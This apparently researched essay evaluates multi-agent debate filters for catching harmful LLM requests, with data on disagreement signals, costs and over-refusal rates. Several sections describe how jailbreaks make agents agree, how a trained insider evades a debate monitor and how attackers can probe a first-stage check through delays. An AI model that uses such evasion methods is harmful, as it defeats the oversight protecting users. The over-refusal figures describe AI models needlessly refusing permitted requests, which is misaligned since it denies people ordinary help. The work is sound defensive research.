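They consider the pattern in the last row, which they call convergent disagreement, the most useful. In one example, a post complained that an unnamed group had lost touch with reality and was destroying what others had built. The agents identified much the same features, including degrading language and a political context. The agents focused on harm and community norms argued for removing the post, while those focused on free expression and the law argued for keeping it. The annotators were also sharply divided.

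The test was to pick out the quarter of posts on which the annotators disagreed most.

| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of verdicts and reasons | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Distance between reasons alone | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the five votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled posts | 0.73 | 0.56 |

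The pattern did better than any measure of the amount of disagreement and about as well as the trained classifier. It outperformed the distance between reasons by a similar margin when the agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3.

Votes alone did poorly because the agents split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 posts. A rule that sent all of these to reviewers would have an F1 of only about 0.49, even if they included all 250 of the most disputed posts. Convergent disagreement is much more selective. If its F1 of 0.59 comes from flagging only those 127 posts, then about 111 of them were among the 250. Reviewers would see few posts unnecessarily, but they would miss more than half of the most disputed ones.

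Giving all five agents the same instructions instead of different personas lowered the F1 to 0.50, slightly below the F1 for the distance between reasons. The personas changed the verdict only on some posts, unlike a critic that must always object, and people often disagreed about those posts too.

Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating the decision when agents agree for similar reasons, but the annotators disagreed more about those posts than about posts where agents agreed for different reasons. This result is tentative because the group contained only 41 posts, but it would make sense if copies that give the same reasons also share blind spots.

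The study supports the claim about dispute on one collection of English posts, but it doesn't support the claim about harm. Even a perfect detector of dispute would not flag a post that every annotator considers hateful, because the annotators agree. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that annotators may also have disagreed because of missing context or careless labelling. The study also didn't test the agents under attack.

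### Agreement as the alarm

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026, in the journal *Security and Safety*) treats agreement among models as the warning of harm. Three small models from different families read a request and its answer, and each votes, without discussion, on whether the answer is harmful. Two "harmful" votes are enough to flag the answer, and the number of votes determines how the system responds. It might log an answer with one vote, send an answer with two for closer review, and take its strictest action on an answer with three.

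They tested all 20 possible trios from a set of six models. The trios judged answers that five other models had given to 5,000 prompts, ranging from everyday questions to jailbreaks. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, provided the reference labels. On average, the share of harmful answers rose with each additional vote that an answer was harmful, most sharply between one vote and two.

This pattern would not show up in the entropy, which is the same for zero objections as for three, and the same for one as for two. The number of objections is therefore more useful for detecting harm than the amount of disagreement.

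Chen and colleagues also compared the mixed judges with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B and with Llama Guard 3, a single safety classifier. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers caught, then the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged. The figures for mixed judges are medians over the 20 trios.

| Source of the answers | Three different judges | Three copies | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
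| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% / 3.5% | 49.6% / 5.4% | 31.6% / 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% / 4.7% | 51.4% / 6.4% | 26.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% / 2.9% | 30.6% / 3.2% | 23.2% / 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% / 10.8% | 37.9% / 4.8% | 36.0% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% / 12.9% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 13.2% / 0.6% |

The mixed judges beat Llama Guard on both measures for the two GLM models. For the two Qwen models, the mixed judges caught more harmful answers but raised more false alarms. Compared with three copies of one model, the mixed judges did better on one measure and worse on the other in all five cases. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that mixing judges gives developers a wider choice of trade-offs, but these figures don't show that a mixed panel is better overall.

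For four of the five models, the typical trio of judges missed at least half of the harmful answers, giving each missed answer one vote or none. So even when no one was trying to fool the judges, their failure to flag an answer was weak evidence that it was safe. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the system to decide what to review, not as a complete safeguard.

The reference labels, which came from Qwen3-235B, are a further weakness. Another model agreed with them on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but fewer than ten of those answers were harmful, so the check provides little information about how reliable the labels are for harmful answers.

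### Variety as a means of repair

Asad and colleagues claim that diversity among the agents helps RedDebate produce safer answers. They measure diversity as the share of rounds with at least one safe and one unsafe answer. The next table shows the results as they added agents, with and without the system's memory of written lessons.

| Agents | Diversity | Unsafe answers | Diversity with lessons | Unsafe answers with lessons |
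|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 52.1% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 24.5% | 22.3% | 6.0% |

Without lessons, the most varied group was also the safest. But the link is weak, because adding a fourth agent raised diversity by 13 percentage points without making the answers safer. The fifth agent was GPT-4o-mini, and Asad and colleagues accept that adding stronger models may explain part of the improvement. With lessons, the safest group was the least varied, presumably because agents that had learned to avoid unsafe answers had less to disagree about.

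The claim is that an agent that has given an unsafe answer is more likely to correct it if another agent has given a safe one. Detecting harm is a separate task, and this experiment can't test it because every request in HarmBench is harmful. Agents might disagree just as often over harmless requests because some of them refuse needlessly, and the experiment can't measure how often such false alarms would occur.

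### When an attack makes the agents agree

The main objection to using disagreement as an alarm is that it would be most likely to miss the most effective jailbreaks, because agents that all comply don't disagree. If a prompt gets past each copy of a model half the time, the chance that two copies disagree is 0.5. If an attacker improves the prompt until it works 95% of the time, that chance falls to 0.095.

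*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal while its internal activity still represents the request as harmful. Persuasive jailbreaks can sometimes change that representation too, so that the model treats a harmful request as harmless. Several copies of the model would then probably make the same mistake, and changing their personas might not help much.

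Discussion can remove whatever disagreement is left. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without reading one another's. A third of the 2,400 questions concerned safety and refusal. Across the three models they tested, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after three rounds of debate than after separate reconsideration.

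In longer runs of twelve rounds, about 94–99% of initially divided groups became unanimous through debate, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered separately. By then, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes. These figures combine different kinds of questions, so they may not hold for refusals alone, and a live filter would rarely run for twelve rounds. But the agents in these runs were honest, and an attacker would add to the pressure to agree.

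An insider can also produce a debate with little disagreement. In Ju and colleagues' debates, the trained insider succeeded without the monitor identifying it 68.5% of the time.

Some debate filters stop when the agents agree. Lin and colleagues' early stopping saves computation, but it also cuts scrutiny short if a jailbreak has misled both the critic and the defender. In debates where agents revise their answers, Asad and colleagues found that unsafe answers could still appear after a round in which every agent had answered safely.

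Agreement among the agents is still some evidence of safety, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose 90% of harmless requests and 60% of successful jailbreaks produce no disagreement. By Bayes' rule, agreement then multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by $0.6/0.9$, which lowers them by only a third.

### Measuring before the agents talk

One response is to record each agent's verdict before it reads the others', so that discussion can't hide a disagreement. Batra and colleagues' results are a good reason to do this, but it doesn't help if a jailbreak has already fooled every agent.

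Nobody seems to have tested whether first-round disagreement can flag harmful requests, but Asad and colleagues' repeated samples give some idea of how well it would work. All five of a model's answers were unsafe for 29.7% of HarmBench requests, and at least one was unsafe for 53.6%, so only 23.9% drew a mix of safe and unsafe answers. Disagreement would have missed more than half of the requests that drew any unsafe answer, because all five answers were unsafe. These were plain requests, and a jailbreak designed to work reliably could produce even less disagreement.

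### Tracking changes of mind

Another reply is to watch for agents that switch from refusing to answering. Unlike the amount of disagreement, a switch shows which way an agent moved, and it can still be detected if all the agents agree by the end.

Yang et al. and Asad et al. both counted changes from safe to unsafe answers on harmful requests, but to measure the damage from discussion rather than to trigger an alarm. Neither reported how often agents drop a refusal on harmless requests. That rate matters because dropping a refusal sometimes corrects an over-refusal, as when an agent first refuses to explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and then answers.

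The method also needs an initial refusal. If a jailbreak persuades all the agents in the first round, there is no switch to record.

The reasons an agent gives for switching may not help to distinguish a correction from a mistake. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents immediately after they had read the others' messages, before they had written any reasoning. Of the agents that later changed their answers, 48.5% to 65.4% already favoured the new answer, depending on the model. The range was only 12.6% to 35.4% when agents reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning in a transcript may therefore come after the change it appears to explain. A program that tracks switches should rely on the verdicts rather than the stated reasons.

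### Using different models

Using different models addresses the objection most directly, because a jailbreak that works on one family may fail on another. Researchers have also tested this reply on harmful requests and answers more than they have tested the other two. In Yang and colleagues' mixed groups, less safe models sometimes refused a request that the safest model had answered. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three copies of Llama all passed a story in which girls humiliate a sexist boy. When Qwen and Gemma replaced two of the copies, the story received two votes against it, enough to flag it. People might well disagree about whether that story is harmful, so it may be a better example of dispute than of harm.

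Chen and colleagues' overall results are less encouraging because the mixed trios didn't clearly beat three copies of the same model. Jailbreaks made up only about 6% of their prompts, and they didn't report separate results for them. Nobody designed these jailbreaks to fool all three judges. An attacker who can query the whole panel could keep rewriting a prompt until every model accepts it.

When one model is much more cautious than the rest, disagreement can be a worse signal of harm than that model's own verdict. In Asad and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B was almost never unsafe, while Grok-3-mini on its own was unsafe on 45% of requests. The two would therefore disagree about safety on fewer than half of the requests, while GPT-OSS-20B's refusals alone would flag nearly all of them. A developer would still need to check how many harmless requests GPT-OSS-20B refuses.

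### The missing test

The most useful experiment would compare transcript divergence with a single classifier on how often each detects jailbreaks and how often each raises false alarms. A short search of the literature found no such test, though one may exist. The closest study is by Chen and colleagues, who report both rates and include a classifier. But the judges in their study never debate, and the study counts objections instead of measuring divergence and doesn't report results for jailbreaks separately.

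Some methods, such as *SentinelNet* (2025), are designed to identify malicious agents inside a debate. A malicious agent leaves different evidence than a hostile user does, because it has to send messages that the other agents can compare with their own.

A fair test would include the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and harmless requests wrapped in similar text. Researchers would record each agent's verdict before the discussion and after every round. They would then set the classifier and the divergence measure to flag the same share of harmless requests, say 5%, and compare how many jailbreaks each caught. Some of the jailbreaks should come from attackers who can query the complete filter, since they have the most reason to make the agents agree.

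The comparison should also include methods that don't need multiple agents. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a single model's internal representations contain signals strong enough to detect jailbreak prompts, without extra models or training. This requires access to the model's internals, which an outside developer may not have. Persuasive jailbreaks that change how the model represents harm could also be harder to detect. But where a jailbreak only suppresses the refusal, the internal signal could remain even if every agent in a debate agreed to answer. Divergence between agents would be worth adding to such a detector, or to an ordinary classifier, only if it caught jailbreaks that the existing method missed.

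## What does a debate filter cost in computation and in harmless requests refused?

A debate filter has to check every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. The longer waits, higher prices and mistaken refusals it causes therefore mostly affect people who pose no threat.

### Calls and tokens

Suppose three agents debate a request for three rounds and a judge then decides. The request is 200 tokens long and each reply is 300. From the second round on, each agent reads the request and all three replies from the previous round. The judge reads the request and all nine replies.

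| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 600 | 900 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Judge | 1 | 2,900 | the verdict |
| Total | 10 | 10,100 | 2,700 before the verdict |

A single model answering the request would read 200 tokens and write about 300, so the debate reads about 50 times as much and writes nine times as much. The agents' instructions add to the reading. If the filter also checks a 300-token draft, each call reads another 300 tokens, which brings the total read to 13,100.

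With $n$ agents, $R$ rounds, a request of $q$ tokens and replies of $a$ tokens, the number of tokens read is

$$(nR+1)\,q + n^2(R-1)\,a + nR\,a$$

The squared term makes the amount of reading rise quickly as agents are added, because each new agent reads all the others and all the others read it. Going from three agents to five raises the reading to 22,700 tokens, the same as doubling the rounds to six.

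The measured ratio of debate tokens to single-model tokens is smaller when the single model also reasons at length. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared debate with one agent reasoning step by step on six sets of questions, three of them about images. Debate used between 3.9 and 6.2 times as many tokens. On medical questions, it used 4,034 tokens per question against the single agent's 653, and accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.9%.

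The price depends on which models are used as well as how many tokens they process. Lin and colleagues calculated what their critic, defender and judge would cost at public prices from July and August 2025. The table shows their figures converted to dollars per million answers checked, and repeats the agreement with human labels for comparison.

| Judge | Agreement (kappa) | Dollars per million |
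|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | −0.01 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | 124 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.70 | 287 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.73 | 413 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.72 | 466 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | 903 |

The first round of debate added $163 to the cost and produced most of the improvement. Later rounds each cost less, presumably because many debates had already stopped, even though there was more text to read by then. The debate cost 34 times as much as Llama Guard, but Llama Guard's labels were useless on this test.

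### How long the user waits

Agents that read only the previous round can write in parallel, but the rounds must run in order, and the judge must wait for the last one. Each round takes as long as its slowest agent. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes three seconds. Three rounds with three agents then take nine seconds if the agents write in parallel, or 27 if they write one at a time, plus the time for the verdict.

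A critic and a defender that answer each other can't work in parallel. Three rounds require six turns in sequence, which take 18 seconds at three seconds a turn, even though the pair writes fewer tokens than three agents would.

A filter on the request can run while the main model drafts its answer, which reduces the added delay but wastes the draft if the filter refuses the request. A filter on the draft can't start until the draft is written. Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, but with this filter a user might wait 12 seconds for the first word instead of starting to read almost at once.

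The debate in *MADRA*, which vets instructions for household robots, took 10 to 15 seconds and about 5,000 tokens per instruction. Each debate cost roughly 5 cents with GPT-4o and a quarter of a cent with GPT-4o-mini. *MADRA* recommends debate for infrequent, high-stakes decisions and advises against it where a robot has to react quickly.

### Why a small error rate matters

If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, nearly all of a filter's refusals would be mistakes at the error rates CourtGuard had on its test suite. Even a filter with a much lower error rate, wrongly refusing 1% of harmless requests, would block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests in a million, and at most 1,000 harmful ones. The last column of the table assumes that the filter catches every harmful request.

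| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of refusals that are mistakes, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 33% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share $d$ of these and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

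The rate $f$ must be about as low as $\pi$ for even half of the refusals to be correct. A veto rule makes this harder because it raises over-refusal.

This calculation also overstates the filter's benefit, because the main model refuses many harmful requests without it. If the model already refuses 90% of them, the filter can prevent at most 100 harmful answers. At an over-refusal rate of 1%, the filter refuses about 100 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, but it isn't if they would only be rude.

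### Household instructions

*MADRA*, published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, reports how often eight models accepted unsafe instructions and how often they refused safe ones. The paper introduces a test of 400 unsafe instructions and 400 safe ones that resemble them. For example, a robot should refuse to put a metal bowl in the microwave but agree to put a ceramic one in.

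Several agents label an instruction safe or unsafe and give reasons. A critic scores each argument for logic, coverage of risks, evidence and clarity, and the agents revise their views after reading the scores. The debate ends when all the agents agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

Each cell in the next table gives the share of unsafe instructions refused, then the share of safe ones refused. The safety prompt tells a single agent to reason about safety first.

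| Model | No safety step | Safety prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.3% / 1.5% | 80.7% / 45.6% | 92.1% / 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.3% / 0.5% | 90.7% / 33.6% | 90.7% / 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4% / 0% | 90.1% / 31.5% | 91.2% / 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% / 0% | 92.9% / 23.8% | 96.8% / 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% / 0% | 91.8% / 20.1% | 92.4% / 15.3% |

Debate was better than the safety prompt for every model, mainly because it refused fewer safe instructions. Refusals of safe instructions also fell during the first two rounds, as agents corrected one another's mistaken judgments that those instructions were harmful. This is some of the best evidence that discussion can reduce over-refusal.

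Compared with no safety step, debate raised the share of safe instructions refused from almost zero to between 8% and 28%. An owner whose robot refused one safe instruction in seven would probably switch the filter off. The rate in a real home would probably be lower, because everyday instructions should be easier to judge than the test instructions, which resembled hazards, but the experiments don't measure it.

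The critic is meant to prevent herd behaviour, in which agents adopt the most common view whatever its merits. The scores give an agent a reason to follow a good argument from a minority. But the critic has no vote, so it can't stop a majority that ignores it.

The choice of critic also had a large effect on over-refusal. With the same three debaters on the new test, the system refused 5.8% of safe instructions and 83.5% of unsafe ones when DeepSeek was the critic, compared with 35.8% and 93.0% when Llama-3 was. GPT-3.5 was arguably the best critic, with the system refusing 12.2% of safe instructions and 93.5% of unsafe ones. This fits poorly with the designers' claim that the critic needs to be more capable than the debaters. A developer would have to measure over-refusal again after changing any of the models.

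### A second agent that can undo a refusal

A filter that only blocks cannot correct the main model's mistaken refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two agents to fix both unsafe answers and needless refusals. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent labels the answer as unsafe, a needless refusal or satisfactory. In the first two cases, the feedback agent also explains what to change, and the conversation agent revises its answer once.

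Both agents started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B and learned by reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Let $R_c$ be 1 if an answer is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The conversation agent's reward is $R_c$. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the improvement it causes:

$$R_c(\text{revised answer}) - R_c(\text{original answer})$$

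The feedback agent gains a point for fixing a bad answer and loses one for spoiling a good one. This reward counts only if the agent's labels match those of a separate grader model, because without this condition the labels became less accurate during training.

The table gives averages over three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
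|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

In both cases, adding a classifier as a filter lowered attack success but raised over-refusal. An untrained feedback agent added to the original model lowered both attack success and over-refusal. After training, the model and feedback agent together did better than every other system on both measures.

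Training a single model lowered over-refusal to 8.6%, so most of the reduction doesn't require a second agent. The trained pair's main advantage over that model was an attack success rate 8.5 percentage points lower.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the untrained conversation agent a fixed sentence, based on the grader's labels, that told it either to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing needlessly. Over-refusal was still 16.6%, higher than with the untrained feedback agent's explanations. An agent apparently needs a reason before it drops a refusal. Responding to reasons is useful when the feedback is honest, but training an agent to accept them might also make it easier for an insider to persuade. The harmful prompts came from existing collections, so the results don't show how the two agents would handle an attacker who knew about the feedback agent.

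The method uses a single critique and revision, which takes much less computation than a long debate. The feedback agent has to read every answer, so each request needs at least two calls. On ordinary requests, the trained agent asked for a revision 6.7% of the time, for an average of 2.07 calls. The untrained agent asked 42.6% of the time, which wastes computation and gives the model more chances to spoil a good answer.

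### Debating only the doubtful cases

The most direct saving is to run a cheap check first and debate only when it is unsure. If the check takes one call and sends 2% of traffic to the ten-call debate, the average is

$$1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.2 \text{ calls}$$

The computation saved depends on how many requests the first check passes on. In *CT0* (2026), a fast model screened requests in about 8 milliseconds each and passed doubtful cases to a slower classifier. On a test made up of jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them, it passed on about 34%. If a ten-call debate handled that share, the average would be 4.4 calls per request, counting the first check as one call. The two stages together also flagged 14.8% of the harmless requests, so adding a second check doesn't guarantee few false alarms.

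Fan and colleagues designed iMAD to predict when a debate will help. One agent answers a question, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in each side. A program extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words and signs of contradiction, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether to start a debate. Stated confidence alone was a poor guide because the agent often gave high confidence to wrong answers.

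Skipping debates can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. On school mathematics, debate corrected 19.1% of answers but changed 14.0% from right to wrong. Across all six question sets, it corrected a wrong answer in only 5% to 19% of cases. Fan and colleagues report that selective debate used up to 92% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%.

These were questions with known answers, not harmful requests. The network learns to skip debate when the first answer is probably right, but also when it is confidently wrong, because debate rarely corrects such answers. A good jailbreak makes a safety filter confidently wrong, so the same rule would save computation by skipping debate on some of the most dangerous requests.

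A developer could also use a measure of disagreement as the trigger, but this requires a first reply from every agent, so a group of three uses three calls before it can save any.

### Stopping early

The agents in *MADRA* agreed on 62% of instructions before any discussion, on 77% after one round, on 88% after two and on 95% after three. If the ten-call debate followed the same pattern, stopped whenever its agents agreed, and used the judge only for what remained, the average would be

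$$3 + 0.38 \times 3 + 0.23 \times 3 + 0.12 \approx 5 \text{ calls}$$

With early stopping, most users would also wait for only one round. The saving is largest on easy requests, which make up most of ordinary traffic. Early stopping can also be combined with a first check. If a one-call check sends 2% of traffic to a five-call debate, the average is 1.1 calls per request. However, early stopping still helps jailbreaks that fool every agent at the start.

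### Holding the debate in advance

Debate can also take place before any user arrives. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, used it to check training data for small classifiers that enforce one company rule each. The method has four steps:

1. A model writes a borderline example, with a label saying whether it breaks the rule.
2. An advocate defends that label and never changes its mind, while a panel of judges questions it.
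3. If all the judges come to accept the label, the example joins the training set. If not, the model rewrites it using their objections, and discards it after too many failures.
4. A small model learns from the accepted examples.

One rule told a customer service agent to redirect anyone who sent the same message three times. In the example, a customer asked whether adding to a bet would raise the payout, and then whether it would lower the payout. Under the intended label, these were different questions, but one judge thought the customer was only rephrasing. The model rewrote the conversation to make the case clearer.

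The next table gives accuracy on the examples that people had written or collected. GPT-4.1-nano is the small model before training.

| Rule | GPT-4.1-nano | After training | GPT-5-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| Employees' locations | 70% | 87% | 87% |
| Format of a research plan | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 73% |

The trained classifier matched or beat a stronger general model on all four rules and needs only one call per check. The test sets held between 112 and 200 examples, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference, but the gains over the untrained version are large. Mazza and Levi report that leaving out the debate made the training data worse.

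This seems the most practical use of debate so far. Users don't wait for the debate, the computation it needs doesn't grow with traffic, and no attacker takes part in it. But the classifier learns any mistakes the judges shared, and a new rule requires new training. The four rules also have little to do with jailbreaks, so it's still unclear whether the method would produce a classifier that resists attack.

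### Attacking the first check

When a check that uses little computation selects which requests to debate, an attacker can target the check instead of the debate. If the check sends a share $s$ of harmful requests to debate and the debate catches a share $d$ of those, the system catches $s \times d$ of all harmful requests. With $s = 0.9$ and $d = 0.95$, that is 85.5%. If an attacker finds a style of prompt that the check sends to debate only 10% of the time, the system catches at most 10% of those prompts, however good the debate is.

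*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a filter that blocked every prompt containing one known attack string but none of 100 fluently written attacks. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, caught most plain harmful requests on the main model tested but none of the fluent attacks. On another model, the same kind of probe caught 49% of the fluent attacks. A developer who tested such a check only on familiar jailbreaks could badly overestimate how well it works.

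An attacker could also use the delay to tell which prompts were flagged as suspicious. If most answers start at once and a few take ten seconds, the attacker can rewrite a prompt until the pause disappears. Someone who wanted only to disrupt the service could send thousands of harmless requests that look suspicious. Each would require 11 calls instead of one, and honest users' requests might have to wait behind them.

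Limits on each account's use would reduce the computation that flooding uses up. Sending a random sample of apparently safe requests to the debate would help reveal what the check misses. Sampling 1% of traffic adds an average of 0.1 calls per request. It would eventually find a widespread attack, but would probably miss a single successful request.

### What single classifiers cost

The best published figures for classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system that increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

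*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with two stages. First, a probe checks every exchange using activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to refuse. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe can't refuse anything by itself.

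The system ran for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the over-refusal rate should be slightly lower. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the older design. Anthropic says in its *next generation constitutional classifiers* announcement that it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

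The final design greatly reduced computation, but the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates its progress on refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final design.

Replacing the second stage with a debate would take far more computation. If 5.5% of requests went to the ten-call debate, it would generate an average of 149 tokens per request across all requests. With agents as large as the main model, this would add about half the computation needed to generate the 300-token answer. Smaller agents would add less, but they would have to be very small to bring the added computation close to 1%.

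There is also stronger evidence that the classifier resists attack. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. No debate filter described so far has faced a comparable test. Developers can also get some diversity with little computation by combining a probe with a classifier, because the two made more independent errors than a pair of classifiers did.

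These figures cover a narrow range of harms. A debate filter meant to catch every kind of harm has a harder task, so it would probably refuse more harmless requests.

Refusal rates also depend on how cautious the company wants to be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with stricter filters, which passed flagged requests to a less capable model. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the company expected this handover in fewer than 5% of sessions, and an immunologist complained that ordinary cancer terminology had set the filters off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered them. The user still got an answer from the weaker model. A debate filter could do the same, which would make its false alarms less disruptive.

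### Does any provider run a debate filter?

No major provider seems to have reported using a debate filter in deployment. *Exstill* (2026) summarises what three companies have published about screening their traffic. Anthropic uses the probe and classifier described above. Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general model, and the combination is more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI runs classifiers and also monitors the behaviour of its GPT-6 Astra model whenever it uses tools, which the company says takes significant computation. The published systems all rely on a single monitor or a first check that takes little computation, though companies may have debate filters they haven't disclosed.

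In the newest of these methods, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude receives a short instruction after each of its replies and writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. These rates are measured against the classifier's labels, so they don't show how many harmful conversations both systems missed.

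A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean thousands of mistaken refusals in the base-rate example. That rate is tolerable for Anthropic's system because it only flags conversations for later investigation and blocks nothing, as BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports. A debate might suit that later stage better than live filtering. If 1% of conversations went to a ten-call debate, this would add an average of 0.1 calls per conversation, and a 15-second delay wouldn't matter.
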